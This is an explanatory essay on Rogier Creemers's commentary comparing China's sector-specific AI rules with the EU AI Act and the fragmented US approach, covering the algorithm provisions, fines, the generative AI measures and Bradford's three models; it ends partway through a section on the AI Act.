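# Rogier Creemers on Chinese, EU and US approaches to regulating AI

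## Who Rogier Creemers is and what he compares

Rogier Creemers is a scholar of Chinese law and digital policy at Leiden University in the Netherlands. He studies how the Chinese government regulates digital technology and uses it to govern. Since 2017 he has also commented on Chinese policy for artificial intelligence (AI), sometimes comparing it with European or American practice. China has issued separate rules for different kinds of AI service. The European Union has one general law, the AI Act of 2024. The United States has no general federal AI law and relies on older statutes, the states and voluntary action by companies.

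Creemers does not appear to have systematically compared Chinese, EU and US approaches to regulating AI. His Leiden University staff page, *Rogier Creemers*, lists several dozen academic works, the latest from 2023, and none is a study of AI law in all three. He discusses the differences in passing in commentaries on Chinese drafts, in interviews and in one essay on ideology, so readers have to piece the comparison together from these.

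### From copyright to AI

Creemers grew up in a small Belgian town and studied Sinology out of interest in the language and history, as he recalls in *EU/China Relations, AI and the Realities of Technology Competition*, an interview with the due diligence and corporate investigations firm Kalavinka Advisors. A year at Peking University turned his attention to present-day China. He then took a second degree, in international relations, and wrote a doctorate in law at Maastricht University on the gap between world trade rules on intellectual property and what happened to copyright in China. He concluded that Chinese copyright law both organised a market and formed part of the state's control of the media. Much of his later work on technology makes a similar point, that a Chinese rule may look familiar to a European lawyer and still serve a purpose that its European counterpart does not.

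Creemers moved to Oxford in 2011 to study Chinese media regulation. The number of internet users in China was growing so fast that he found he could say nothing useful about the media without covering the internet, which led him to study hardware makers, platform companies and China's diplomacy on digital questions. He is now assistant professor in modern Chinese studies at Leiden. In 2017 the Dutch Research Council (NWO) awarded him a Vidi, a grant for researchers some years past their doctorate, for "The Smart State: Big Data, Artificial Intelligence and the Law in China", a project on how the government uses data to improve its own administration. An edited book, *The Emergence of China's Smart State*, followed in 2023.

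Creemers directs a project on China and global cybersecurity at the Leiden Asia Centre, funded by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He also co-founded DigiChina, a joint initiative with Stanford University and the Washington think tank New America that translates Chinese documents on technology policy and publishes commentary on them. When Chinese regulators released a draft on recommendation algorithms on 27 August 2021, Toner, Creemers and Webster (2021) produced a full English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, dated the same day. Creemers's comments on the wording of that draft are therefore about a text he helped translate.

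### Reading the documents

Creemers reads Chinese laws, draft rules and policy papers closely and relates each one to the others. In Leiden University's *Browsing Chinese policy documents with AI* (2023), he argues that a party of 95 million members has to tell its own people what to do, and that white papers, reports and local regulations written for that purpose are informative. Many people dismiss such papers as propaganda, which he grants may be true of documents made for foreigners. The papers are hard to work through because there are so many of them and their prose is, in his words, "absolutely terrible", so in 2023 he obtained a further NWO grant to screen policy documents with AI. He hoped the results would also help Dutch officials, who in his experience tend to look at a single Chinese law and cannot easily see where it fits.

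His comment on the 2021 draft, in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), is a fair example of his work. It makes two points that someone reading the draft quickly and on its own would miss. He infers from the term that defines the draft's scope, "Internet information services", that the rules would bind companies but not government bodies. He also traces the draft's grading of algorithms by importance to earlier schemes for network and data security.

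Creemers draws on conversations as well as documents. In *How China Wants to Tame Tech's Use of Algorithms*, an interview with Schoenmakers (2021) for the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, he repeats what Chinese contacts had told him three or four years earlier about why the government was holding back from regulating the country's technology companies. He also takes part in expert dialogues between China and Europe. Such conversations give reasons for policy that a legal text leaves out, but he does not name the people he spoke to, and readers cannot check what they told him.

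The most obvious limit of this method is that published rules show what a regulator may do to a company, but not how often it does so or to whom. That information has to come from penalties, court cases or the companies themselves. Creemers acknowledged part of this gap in 2023, when he said it would "ultimately" be nice to see how local governments carry out national technology policy, but that his project aimed first at building a method. Drafts can also mislead readers about how firmly the government stands behind a proposal. In the Kalavinka interview, Creemers mentions proposed rules on online games that would have sharply reduced the companies' earnings. The companies protested, and the senior official responsible lost the job.

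Private instructions are harder still to study, because a telephone call leaves no document to read. Creemers told Schoenmakers that propaganda authorities were constantly telling media organisations, often by telephone, how to treat a subject and which content to put first. He could only presume that this was still going on. These calls may matter more to an editor than the published rule.

Brussee, who also works at Leiden, found in *Mitigating Missingness in Analysing Chinese Policy* that publication under China's "open government information" initiative rose until the mid-to-late 2010s and then began to fall. Brussee warns that researchers may mistake a change in openness for a change in policy. Creemers told Kalavinka Advisors that he still found policy and regulatory texts easy to get, although some databases, such as the business-information service Wind, had become harder to access.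 These accounts can both be true. Regulators have to publish the rules they want companies to obey, so national AI rules are probably among the last texts to disappear. Local documents, which might show how officials apply those rules, seem more likely to disappear.

### The three systems in outline

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and data, is the most important body for AI in China. It is both a government agency and the office of a Communist Party commission, a good example of what scholars call the party-state, in which the Party and the government it directs form one system of rule. The CAC gained primary authority over online content in 2014. In *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a DigiChina forum from April 2023, Creemers observes that the CAC has since produced very similar rules for one kind of online content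 after another, and that its AI rules follow the same pattern.

Three of its rules form the core of the system:

- The algorithm provisions cover the software that decides which posts, goods or delivery jobs a person sees. The CAC drafted them in August 2021, and they have been in force since March 2022.
- The deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023, are mainly about deepfakes, meaning artificial images, sound and video that pass for real.
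- The generative AI measures cover public services that produce text, images and other content. The CAC published a draft in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, and the final version took effect that August.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writing in the same DigiChina forum, calls this a "vertical" approach, with a separate rule for each application, rather than a "horizontal" one, in which one law covers most uses. But the rules share an algorithm filing system, which began with the first rule and is used in the later ones. It requires developers to register certain algorithms with the CAC, assess their security and disclose how they trained them.

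All three rank low in Chinese law. Statutes of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, rank highest, followed by regulations of the State Council (the cabinet) and then rules issued by ministries and agencies such as the CAC. A rule's rank affects the penalties it can impose. Creemers pointed out in 2021 that, under a ceiling dating from 1996, a ministry-level rule could not impose a fine above 30,000 yuan (about $4,600) for an ordinary business infringement. Heavier penalties come from statutes such as the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which also applies to AI companies when they handle personal data.

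The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The EU published the final text on 12 July 2024, and the Act came into force that August, with its duties starting in stages over the following years. As an EU regulation, it binds companies and public authorities that use AI in every member state, without national parliaments having to pass it again. Sajduk and Dziwisz (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of AI Development Strategies*, describe it as horizontal and risk-based, sorting AI systems into four levels with duties that increase with the danger.

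| Level of risk | Example | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Scoring people on their social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified treatment | A ban, in application since 2 February 2025 |
| High | Software that ranks job applicants | Risk management, documentation and human oversight, among other duties |
| Limited | A customer-service chatbot | Telling users that they are dealing with a machine |
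| Minimal | A spam filter | Almost nothing new |

Separate duties apply to the makers of general-purpose models, the large systems on which other companies build their products. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The United States has no federal counterpart to either. In October 2022 the Biden administration published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but it was non-binding guidance. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) compares it with the European and Chinese measures of the same period. Regulators and courts mostly apply laws that are older than the technology. An employer whose software screens out applicants by race can face a claim under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted books had gone to court as an ordinary copyright dispute in more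 than 70 lawsuits by the end of 2025. States add their own laws, such as California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to take steps against serious risks. Much of the rest depends on companies' own safety policies, which they are largely free to change.

The count of lawsuits comes from the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, in which the researcher Xiaotong Sun starts from a well-known typology by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Bradford calls the American system market-driven, the European one rights-oriented and the Chinese one state-led. Creemers distinguishes Chinese from European rules somewhat differently, by what a rule is for and whom it binds. Sun also cites Wenlong Li's objection that such typologies miss the conflicts inside each system and the gap between formal texts and their enforcement. The point about enforcement applies to Creemers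 as well, since he too works mostly from texts.

### What he wrote, and when

His first commentary on Chinese AI policy dates from August 2017, when he and three DigiChina colleagues examined the government's plan to lead the world in AI. His most theoretical text is *The Ideology Behind China's AI Strategy* (2020), an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta. It covers China's AI plans, the development of Party ideology that made AI a priority, and the tensions that AI may expose, such as the one between systems that make their own decisions and a Party that insists on making the final one. The essay also compares attitudes in China and Silicon Valley, though it contains little about law. In both places, Creemers finds a belief that the right code and enough data can solve social problems, which the critic Evgeny Morozov calls "solutionism". He thinks this belief is mistaken because,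 he argues, governing means acting on incomplete information, and a purely technical logic leaves little room for judgment and accountability.

The Kalavinka interview is undated but must have taken place in the first months of 2024. Creemers expects the AI Act to come into force "by the summer", the interviewer asks about a possible election of Donald Trump, and a research report is due in May. Creemers also calls the draft rules on online games recent, and they appeared in December 2023.

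Since then he has mostly spoken to the press, and briefly. The Dutch version of his staff page, also titled Leiden University's *Rogier Creemers*, lists an appearance on the radio programme *Dr Kelder en Co* about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model caused a stir in early 2025; the headline has him saying that it departs from the American model. In March 2025, according to Leiden University's *Rogier Creemers in Times Higher Education*, he explained that the Chinese government expects companies to support its development goals. And in Leiden University's *Rogier Creemers on CNN about Sundance 2.0* (2026) he remarks that such apps become potentially more harmful as they become more capable. (The app is Seedance 2.0, a video generator from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok; the university misspelled it.)

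| Date | Text | Kind | State of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Creemers, for Nesta | Essay | Not yet proposed |
| 27 August 2021 | DigiChina, on the draft algorithm provisions | Commentary | Proposal four months old |
| 17 September 2021 | Schoenmakers, for the China Media Project | Interview | Proposal |
| April 2023 | DigiChina, on the draft generative AI measures | Commentary | European Parliament yet to adopt its position |
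| Early 2024 | Kalavinka Advisors | Interview | Agreed, not yet in force |
| Early 2025 | *Dr Kelder en Co*, listed by Leiden University | Radio comment | In force |
| March 2025 | *Times Higher Education*, reported by Leiden University | Press comment | In force, bans in application |
| February 2026 | CNN, reported by Leiden University | Press comment | In force, duties for general-purpose models in application |

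Most of Creemers's comparison predates the final AI Act. He says the most about Europe in the 2021 interview, which does not discuss the Act. His European examples there are the right to privacy, consumer protection and the package of laws on digital markets and services that EU legislators were then considering. His only point about the Act in the Kalavinka interview is that it will do a lot to harmonise Europe's approach. He then turns to what he considers the real obstacle for European AI, a shortage of money, market incentives and data. His comments from 2025 and 2026 are about companies and their products.

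## What he finds in the Chinese rules

### Whom the algorithm provisions bind

Creemers's closest reading of a Chinese AI rule is his four-paragraph commentary of August 2021 on the draft algorithm provisions, which begins with whom the draft would bind. Article 2, as translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2021), covers the use of recommendation algorithms to provide "Internet information services". Creemers explains in DigiChina that the term includes social media, online shopping and ride-hailing, but not the work of government bodies. It therefore does not cover police use of facial recognition. When Schoenmakers asked whether the government faced any limits on such technology, Creemers answered that these rules set none, but that other rules, mostly regional, restrict which departments may install it.

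No clause in the draft exempts the state by name. The exclusion follows from the kind of activity that Article 2 covers, so a ministry that ran a news app with personalised recommendations might conceivably fall under that article. Every penalty in the draft is for service providers. Officials must process a complete filing within 30 working days and keep the trade secrets they see confidential, but no article sets a fine for officials who fail to do so.

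Creemers sees the same pattern in the Personal Information Protection Law, which the legislature had passed a week earlier. The law gives consumers and employees rights against companies, but it does not give citizens strong rights they could enforce against the state, such as the right to privacy that Europeans have.

### What the provisions ask of companies

Chinese authorities had long censored online material and published their own propaganda. Creemers reads the draft as the CAC's first comprehensive attempt to control the order in which people see what is online. With so much available, selection matters more than it did when information was scarce. Article 11 requires companies to "vigorously present" content in line with mainstream values on front pages, in lists of popular searches and in pop-up windows. Article 13 forbids them to manipulate search results and topic lists to influence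 public opinion. Together, the articles let companies do the ranking but not make the political choice of what to favour.

The draft may have changed less in practice than on paper. Creemers told Schoenmakers that the authorities could already intervene fairly easily, and that the draft gave them "a clear and non-negotiable process" for doing so. He links this to the Party's wish under Xi Jinping to have a legal basis for everything it does. He thinks the aim is to centralise power and discipline the bureaucracy, with some transparency, rather than to constrain the state.

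He also finds a paternalism in the draft that has little to do with politics. Article 8 forbids algorithms that lead users into addiction or "high-value consumption", and Article 16 protects minors from content that might encourage unsafe behaviour. The worry about consumption is partly about debt, since Alibaba and Tencent lend to shoppers as well as selling to them. Creemers thinks Chinese leaders had concluded from the American experience that too much consumer credit destabilises an economy.

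Article 18, on pricing, prohibits "unreasonably differentiated treatment" of consumers based on their habits and preferences, a practice nicknamed in Chinese "using big data to kill the mature". A platform estimates how much each customer will pay and charges loyal customers more without telling them. Paul Triolo of the Paulson Institute, commenting alongside Creemers in DigiChina, adds that owners of expensive phones also paid more for the same goods.

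Article 17 covers workers who get their jobs through an app. Chinese media had been reporting on food couriers whose delivery apps timed their work and pushed them to go faster. The article requires platforms to "establish and perfect" their algorithms for orders, pay, working time and rewards, and to protect workers' rights. It sets no maximum shift and no minimum time for a delivery, so a company could satisfy its wording in many ways.

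Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was more doubtful than Creemers about what users would gain. Article 15 would let users turn off recommendations and change the tags a service attaches to them. On Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, these tags explain only a small part of what a person sees. Which videos someone watches, and for how long, matters at least as much, and Toner did not see how the company could show that concisely.

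The final text, which Creemers translated by revising the English version of the draft, supports some of this doubt (Toner, Creemers and Webster 2022, *Translation*). Users can choose or delete tags but can no longer revise them. Their right to demand an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them has become a duty on the provider to give one. The final text also drops a ban on discriminatory tags. It expands other protections. The article on workers, now Article 20, mentions pay, rest and holidays, and a new article requires services to look after elderly users and help protect them from fraud.

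Creemers also notes that the draft would sort algorithms by importance. The criteria in Article 19 include a service's power to influence opinion or mobilise people, its number of users, the sensitivity of its data and how far it interferes in what users do. A service with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities" would have to file its algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch and undergo a security assessment. The draft does not specify what a high grade on the other criteria would mean for a company.

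### A fine of 30,000 yuan

The draft set fines of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan, which a company would face only if it refused to correct a fault or the circumstances were grave. Creemers called the upper figure "pocket change" for a company like Alibaba. He suggested to Schoenmakers that the CAC might get round the ceiling by fining a company for each infraction, which would add up to a lot of money if 10 million customers were affected. He did not give a total, but 10 million fines of 30,000 yuan would come to 300 billion yuan, or about $46 billion.

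Under *Article 99* of the EU AI Act, the top fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3%, again whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 100 billion yuan, for example, could be fined up to 7 billion yuan for the most heavily penalised breaches and 3 billion yuan for most others.

| Rule | Calculation | Maximum fine |
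|---|---|---|
| Chinese draft, one infraction | Fixed ceiling | 30,000 yuan |
| Chinese draft, one infraction per customer | 30,000 × 10 million | 300 billion yuan |
| AI Act, banned practice | 7% of 100 billion | 7 billion yuan |
| AI Act, most other breaches | 3% of 100 billion | 3 billion yuan |

The single Chinese fine is too small to matter to the company, while the multiplied one is three times its annual revenue. If the fine is counted per customer, the Chinese total would exceed the European maximum at about 233,000 customers. Under the AI Act, the number of people a company has harmed also affects the fine, but only as one factor in setting it below the maximum. Each member state decides whether and to what extent its public authorities can be fined. The European Parliament and Council (2026) amended the Act in June 2026 but did not change the maximum fine.

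Creemers's loophole would not have applied to the most obvious case, overcharging loyal customers, because Article 28 of the draft leaves breaches of the articles on workers and pricing to other laws. A company that overcharged 10 million loyal customers would not have faced the 30,000 yuan fine even once, though it could have faced that fine for failing to tell them that an algorithm was choosing what they saw. The draft also allowed the CAC to suspend a service's "information updates", and a few days without new content would probably cost a news or video app far more than 30,000 yuan.

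Creemers wrote in August 2021 that the maximum fines would probably rise, because the legislature had recently revised the Administrative Punishment Law, and they soon did. On 15 November, China's State Council issued its *Notice on Further Implementing the Administrative Punishment Law* (2021), which raised the limit on fines under ministry rules to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 where a breach harms people's life, health or financial security. The CAC approved the final algorithm provisions the next day. In Toner and colleagues' translation, the provisions set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, the new maximum for an ordinary case.

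For the invented company, this is still a millionth of its turnover. Multiplied by 10 million customers, it would come to a trillion yuan, and it is even harder to imagine anyone collecting that much. The State Council also instructs agencies in its notice to keep penalties in proportion to the offence, so the loophole looks less promising than it did in the interview.

### The generative AI measures and a forecast

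Creemers found the draft generative AI measures of April 2023 "unsurprising" because the banned content lists, provider liability and security requirements all followed the CAC's usual pattern. The draft, which he helped translate (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023, *Translation*), supports him on each point. Article 4 requires output to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and prohibits, among other things, subversion, separatism, pornography and false information. Article 5 makes the provider responsible as the producer of whatever its system generates. Article 6 requires a security assessment and a filing under the algorithm provisions.

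Other contributors to the same DigiChina forum saw more that was new in the rules. Toner pointed to Article 7, which would require providers to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. She thought Chinese developers would struggle to assemble large enough datasets that met this requirement. She also doubted that Article 5 would work when one company builds a model and another builds an app on it, because the model's developer would be responsible for the app developer's choices. Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, noted that language models learn patterns in text and cannot distinguish truth from falsehood, so a duty to produce only accurate content could be very expensive to meet.

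The final version suggests that both readings were partly right. The draft had required providers to ensure the quality of their data, but according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), they now had to take effective measures to improve it. The CAC and six other regulators also dropped the draft's fine of up to 100,000 yuan and excluded services that are not offered to the public. They kept the producer's responsibility for content and the security assessment for services that can influence public opinion. So the regulators made concessions mostly on the new provisions and kept the older mechanisms that Creemers had recognised.

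He also predicted that regulation and industrial policy would both push Chinese services "in a rather different direction" from ChatGPT. Baidu had announced partnerships for its Ernie chatbot with makers of cars and household goods, and people do not usually ask such products for political opinions. The government's five-year plan gave priority to services for disabled people and for poorer rural areas, where AI might make up for a shortage of doctors and teachers. He therefore expected Chinese generative AI to develop through narrower tasks, with ample government support, and to attract fewer headlines than its Western counterparts.

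The part about narrow tasks and few headlines turned out to be wrong. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is a general-purpose model used for mathematics, programming and conversation. It made news around the world, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges that it put Chinese models "squarely at the global frontier". Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi are also general-purpose, and in 2026 they are among the strongest models that anyone can download. The video generator Seedance 2.0 also drew attention as a product in its own right.

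Creemers's forecast was more accurate about what the government would encourage. The Carnegie Endowment reports that after R1's release, China's leaders urged local governments to speed up the use of AI in critical infrastructure. Creemers had this kind of practical application in mind, although their call does not show whether AI has reached the rural clinics and schools he mentioned.

His prediction may have been wrong partly because he expected the constraints to be tighter than they were. After ChatGPT's release, according to the same Carnegie analysis, Beijing prioritized economic stimulus and regulatory flexibility so that its companies could catch up with American ones. The softer final measures fit that account. A technical reason seems at least as important. A company can build one general model and adapt it for a car, a hospital and a chatbot, so demand for narrow applications gives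 it no reason to avoid a general one.

### Society as a system to engineer

Creemers finds that the Chinese state uses the rules to try to steer what people read, how much they buy and how employers treat them. He had already offered an explanation in his 2020 essay for Nesta. The essay starts with the AI principles that Chinese companies and expert groups published in 2019. These promised respect for privacy, dignity and freedom, much as Western ones did, yet the state was using AI for repressive surveillance. Creemers thinks Party ideology explains how Chinese leaders can reconcile the two.

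The central assumption, as Creemers describes it, is that society obeys objective laws (*guilü*), as nature does. He traces this assumption to several sources. Imperial doctrine prized order and harmony. Marxism offered what its followers took to be a scientific theory of history, and Leninism added a disciplined party to put the theory into effect. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping turned to science and technology to catch up with richer countries. Around the same time, scientists such as Qian Xuesen, best known for his work on China's missiles, explored whether the theory of complex systems could help predict and control society.

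If there is one correct account of how society works, and one party that understands it, then conflict means that somebody has made a mistake. On this view, the government's task is to build systems that keep the well-meaning majority from making mistakes and protect the Party from its enemies. Individuals can have rights, but only if those rights do not interfere with the Party's programme. This is consistent with an AI rule that protects couriers from their employers' software but not from the police.

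AI appeals to leaders who think this way because engineering a society takes enormous amounts of information. They hope to get more truthful information from sensors and shared databases than they get from local officials. Creemers finds the same outlook in the government's 2017 AI plan, which he discusses in the Nesta essay. One paragraph of the plan presents AI as a way both to improve services such as education and medical care and to detect changes in the public mood early enough to prevent unrest.

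Creemers does not claim that ideology explains everything in the rules. He told Schoenmakers that regulators also saw the campaign against the big platforms as a chance to gain staff, money and prestige, and that no ministry wanted to look idle while another acted. The algorithm provisions partly support this. The CAC was the only national regulator in the draft, but three other departments had joined it by the final version, and the market regulator was probably responsible for a new article against monopolistic behaviour. The belief that society can be engineered helps explain why the state intervenes so widely, but it is less useful for explaining why a particular agency writes a particular article.

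In the last part of the Nesta essay, Creemers argues that the project also has an internal difficulty. Chinese leaders want systems that correct social problems with little supervision, but if those systems learn and decide for themselves, they encroach on the Party's monopoly over political decisions, which it has held since 1949. This matters little in healthcare, where people broadly agree on what a good result is, but much more in the courts. Keeping a human in charge protects the Party's authority but may also preserve the faults of the officials the technology was supposed to bypass.

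Poor data could hold the project back before that question becomes pressing. Companies resist sharing information, and decades of corruption have made the government's records less reliable. Creemers expects the engineering approach to backfire even with perfect data when people's goals conflict, as in education, where the most efficient way to teach is not always the best.

The algorithm provisions, which came a year after the essay, settle the matter for companies in the Party's favour. Article 11 requires platforms to maintain a mechanism for "manual intervention" in what their software displays. The provisions do not require a similar mechanism for courts that use software to help judge cases.

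## How he compares China with Europe and the United States

### Rules of purpose and rules of principle

Creemers told Schoenmakers that the algorithm provisions do not limit the government's use of facial recognition because China very rarely makes rules that apply to everyone regardless of who they are. Chinese rules, he said, are "always or nearly always purpose driven". Regulators want a particular result, such as less consumer debt, and write detailed instructions for whoever can bring it about. He calls these rules of purpose and contrasts them with rules of principle, such as the European right to privacy, which a resident holds against individuals, companies and governments.

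Creemers's distinction combines two ideas, why a rule exists and whom it binds. These often go together, but not always. A speed limit, for example, exists to prevent accidents, but it also binds government ministers. Most of the problems in applying his distinction to actual AI laws arise because he does not separate the two ideas.

The comparison captures a difference in what a citizen has to prove. Someone with a right against everybody can invoke it and require the authority to justify its actions. Someone relying on a rule written for a particular purpose must first show that it covers the authority in question. For example, a rule for delivery companies can't be used against the police.

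### The same camera in a shop and at a station

Suppose a shopping centre installs a camera that recognises faces, and the police install the same model at the metro station next door.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law since 2018, forbids the shopping centre to identify people by their faces unless an exception applies, most obviously explicit consent. The police come under a separate directive, which allows them to process facial data for identification only where strictly necessary. People can invoke the same fundamental right to privacy against both, although a court may accept reasons from the police that it would not accept from the shopping centre.

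The AI Act adds a ban on live facial recognition by police in public places. Police may still use it to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in serious cases, but a court or an independent authority normally has to approve the use first. The ban does not cover the shopping centre, so here European law is stricter with the state than with a company.

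China's Personal Information Protection Law allows cameras that identify people in public places only if they are necessary for public security and a sign announces them. Using the images for any other purpose requires each person's separate consent. These rules formally apply to both the police and shopping centres. They stop a shopping centre from using faces for marketing without consent, but they hardly restrict the police, whose job is public security.

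Chinese law also places duties on the state more directly. DigiChina's *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (2021) finds that a draft of the privacy law covered "state organs", including ministries, courts and legislatures. The draft required them to stay within their legal powers and collect no more data than their tasks required. They also had to notify people and obtain consent, with broad exceptions, including when doing so would impede their work.

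The same analysis gives much less reason for hope about enforcement. If an agency broke the rules, the body above it would order a correction and discipline the officials responsible. In December 2020 China's highest court had added privacy disputes to its list of civil cases, which made it easier to sue a company, but it had not added them to the list of cases against government agencies. Courts were reluctant to hear national security matters, and people who challenged administrative decisions seldom won. Still, public complaints and lawsuits over surveillance had led some cities to impose bans. That fits Creemers's remark that the limits on government departments were mostly regional.

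Creemers's claim that China rarely makes general rules is somewhat too broad, because the privacy law does bind the state in general terms. He was more exact three weeks earlier in DigiChina, where he wrote that recent legislation avoided creating "strong enforceable rights" for citizens against the state. A commuter who objects to a police camera can point to a duty in the law but will struggle to get it enforced.

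Creemers did not apply the distinction to the United States, where it fits badly because no single right protects people from both the police and a shopping centre. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before they scan a face, but it exempts state and local government. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the police but does not bind a shopping centre.

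### What China and Europe have in common

Later in the interview with Schoenmakers, Creemers said that the EU's aims, especially in consumer protection, were "not far removed" from China's. Both faced the same problem, and "there are only so many different possible solutions". Large platforms can dictate terms to shoppers and to the traders who sell through them. A government can make the platforms explain themselves, make them let users opt out, prohibit particular practices or reduce the platforms' market power, but it has few other options. He said that the "Great Rectification", his name for China's campaign to regulate its platforms, was also under way in Europe.

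He correctly expected many more European rules on algorithms. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling the user. This is similar to the Chinese right to turn off personalised recommendations.

The remedies for pricing differ more. An online seller in the EU must tell customers when software has personalised a price, whereas the Chinese provisions prohibit unreasonable differences between customers. For delivery workers, the EU adopted a directive on platform work in 2024, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026. Under the directive, only a human can decide to dismiss a worker. The Chinese article on couriers concentrates on pay, hours and rest. So Creemers was right that the problems are alike, but regulators had a wider choice of solutions than he suggested.

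Chinese data law resembles the EU's partly because China borrowed from it. Creemers told Kalavinka Advisors that Chinese data protection legislation "has obviously been inspired by the GDPR". He examined the legislation at greater length in "China's emerging data protection framework" (*Journal of Cybersecurity*, 2022). *Data Protection in China*, published by the European cyber diplomacy project EU Cyber Direct, reports that some of the academics who helped draft the Chinese rules openly acknowledged the European influence.

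European influence cannot be the whole explanation, though. In *Data Protection and Reallocation Should Have Equal Importance* (2021), an interview for the Peking University journal *PKU Financial Review*, Creemers pointed out that the Chinese law drew on initiatives going back to 2005, more than a decade before the EU adopted the GDPR. He said legislators wanted to give people more control over their data, stop fraud and regulate businesses built on data, while making sure that government departments could still do their work.

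EU Cyber Direct describes how the privacy law's idea of harm expanded during drafting, from plain wrongdoing such as data theft to include the algorithms that platforms use to recommend content and organise labour. A European lawyer would recognise much of that law, but the other half of the Chinese system, the Data Security Law, has no close European model. Also from 2021, it covers every kind of data, including records from factories and infrastructure, and grades them by their importance to national security and the public interest.

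Jia (2024), in *Authoritarian Privacy*, discusses three reasons scholars often give for why a government that watches its citizens so closely would want a privacy law: to advance the digital economy, gain influence abroad and protect national security. Jia accepts all three as factors but thinks the party-state also uses privacy law to strengthen its legitimacy at a time of widespread digital abuse. Creemers similarly calls the algorithm rules partly populist and describes them as a response to "claims by the population". On this account, it makes sense for a privacy law to restrict companies much more than the police, because the Party gets credit for protecting people and gives up little of its own power.

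Creemers does not expect these similarities to bring the governments together. He told Kalavinka Advisors that there was "little or no interaction" between China and Western states on digital governance, and that he saw no comprehensive global regime emerging in the foreseeable future. He also said in the interview that Europe seemed to be moving towards an industrial policy "that isn't a million miles removed from the Chinese approach".

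### Online morals and American monopolies

Creemers wrote in DigiChina that the Party's paternalism about the morality of online services is "largely absent in Europe or the United States". This is less true now, at least for children. New York passed a law in 2024 against showing minors "addictive" feeds without a parent's consent. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, to remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours to take a break. Both laws resemble the Chinese provisions. The contrast still holds fairly well for adults, since the Chinese rules also require platforms to promote mainstream values and not to lead adults into excessive spending.

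Creemers says much less about the United States than about Europe. When Schoenmakers asked about similar regulations elsewhere, Creemers said there were some in Europe but none in the United States, because the technology companies are there and Americans "strongly believe in having unregulated monopolies". He added that this might change. He said the American debate was more about antitrust law, which limits monopolies, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which social media companies do not count as publishers of what their users post.

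Antitrust did turn out to matter. In August 2024 a federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. That case is hard to reconcile with Creemers's remark about a belief in *unregulated* monopolies. The remark was too sweeping even in 2021, when Illinois had already regulated face scans for 13 years. He was thinking of the federal government and the big platforms and left out the states, which have since passed most of the American rules on AI.

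Creemers was more careful in an interview with *PKU Financial Review* three months later. The interviewer said that American legislators wanted to break up large companies, European authorities fined them and gave users rights, and Chinese authorities also took seats on company boards. Creemers replied that all these governments faced rapidly growing private power. He compared this with the formation of the modern European state, which took political power from kings, aristocrats, guilds and the Church. He thought governments might again take powers from private hands, but how they did so would depend on national circumstances. The United States, he said, "obviously" saw the relationship between government and business differently from China.

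By January 2023, Chinese state-backed entities had taken tiny stakes in two Alibaba subsidiaries that oversaw a video platform and a web browser. According to Leiden University's *Rogier Creemers on CNBC about China's big tech policy* (2023), Creemers saw this as part of a larger plan and said that no government was as ambitious as China's in regulating big tech.

### Bradford's three models

Bradford's well-known *Digital Empires* compares the market-driven, state-driven and rights-driven models of the US, China and the EU. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, thinks this framing still matters because the three powers continue to set the pace and boundaries of digital governance.

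The labels are Bradford's, but much of what Creemers says fits them. He gives a right as his example of a European rule, and he describes an American faith in private companies. Leiden University reported his comment to *Times Higher Education* about Chinese companies' duty to support the government, which fits the state-driven label.

Creemers also finds similarities between the three models. He groups China with Europe, and apart from the United States, on consumer protection, but with California on technology itself. In his essay for Nesta, he writes that Beijing and Silicon Valley share a faith in technical solutions and that both want to remove imperfections from social life by "programming" how individuals behave. Calling the American system "market-driven" identifies who holds power in it but leaves out the idea of society they may share with Chinese planners.

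Calling China's approach "state-driven" can also oversimplify it. *State, Society, and Market* describes a dominant international narrative in which every benefit of Chinese AI policy serves the regime's survival, and even prosperity is a means of control. The paper cites a 2020 work by Creemers in this discussion. In his interviews, at least, Creemers also points to consumer complaints, ministries' competition for budgets, and officials' worries about debt. These pressures arise within a system that the Party controls, but they explain particular rules better than regime survival does.

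### Is the AI Act a rule of principle?

The AI Act does not fit neatly on the European side of his distinction. Almada and Radu (2024) explain in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power to do so, and that they have given it the power to create a single market but not a power to protect fundamental rights in itself. EU legislators therefore based the Act mainly on their power over the internal market and took its method from product safety law, which they had used for decades.

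The EU regulates high-risk AI systems much as it does other regulated products. The provider must make sure that a system meets technical requirements before selling it, and usually checks this itself. The provider must then monitor the system in use and correct faults, or risk a fine or the loss of access to the EU market. Private bodies write the technical standards that help determine what the requirements mean in practice.

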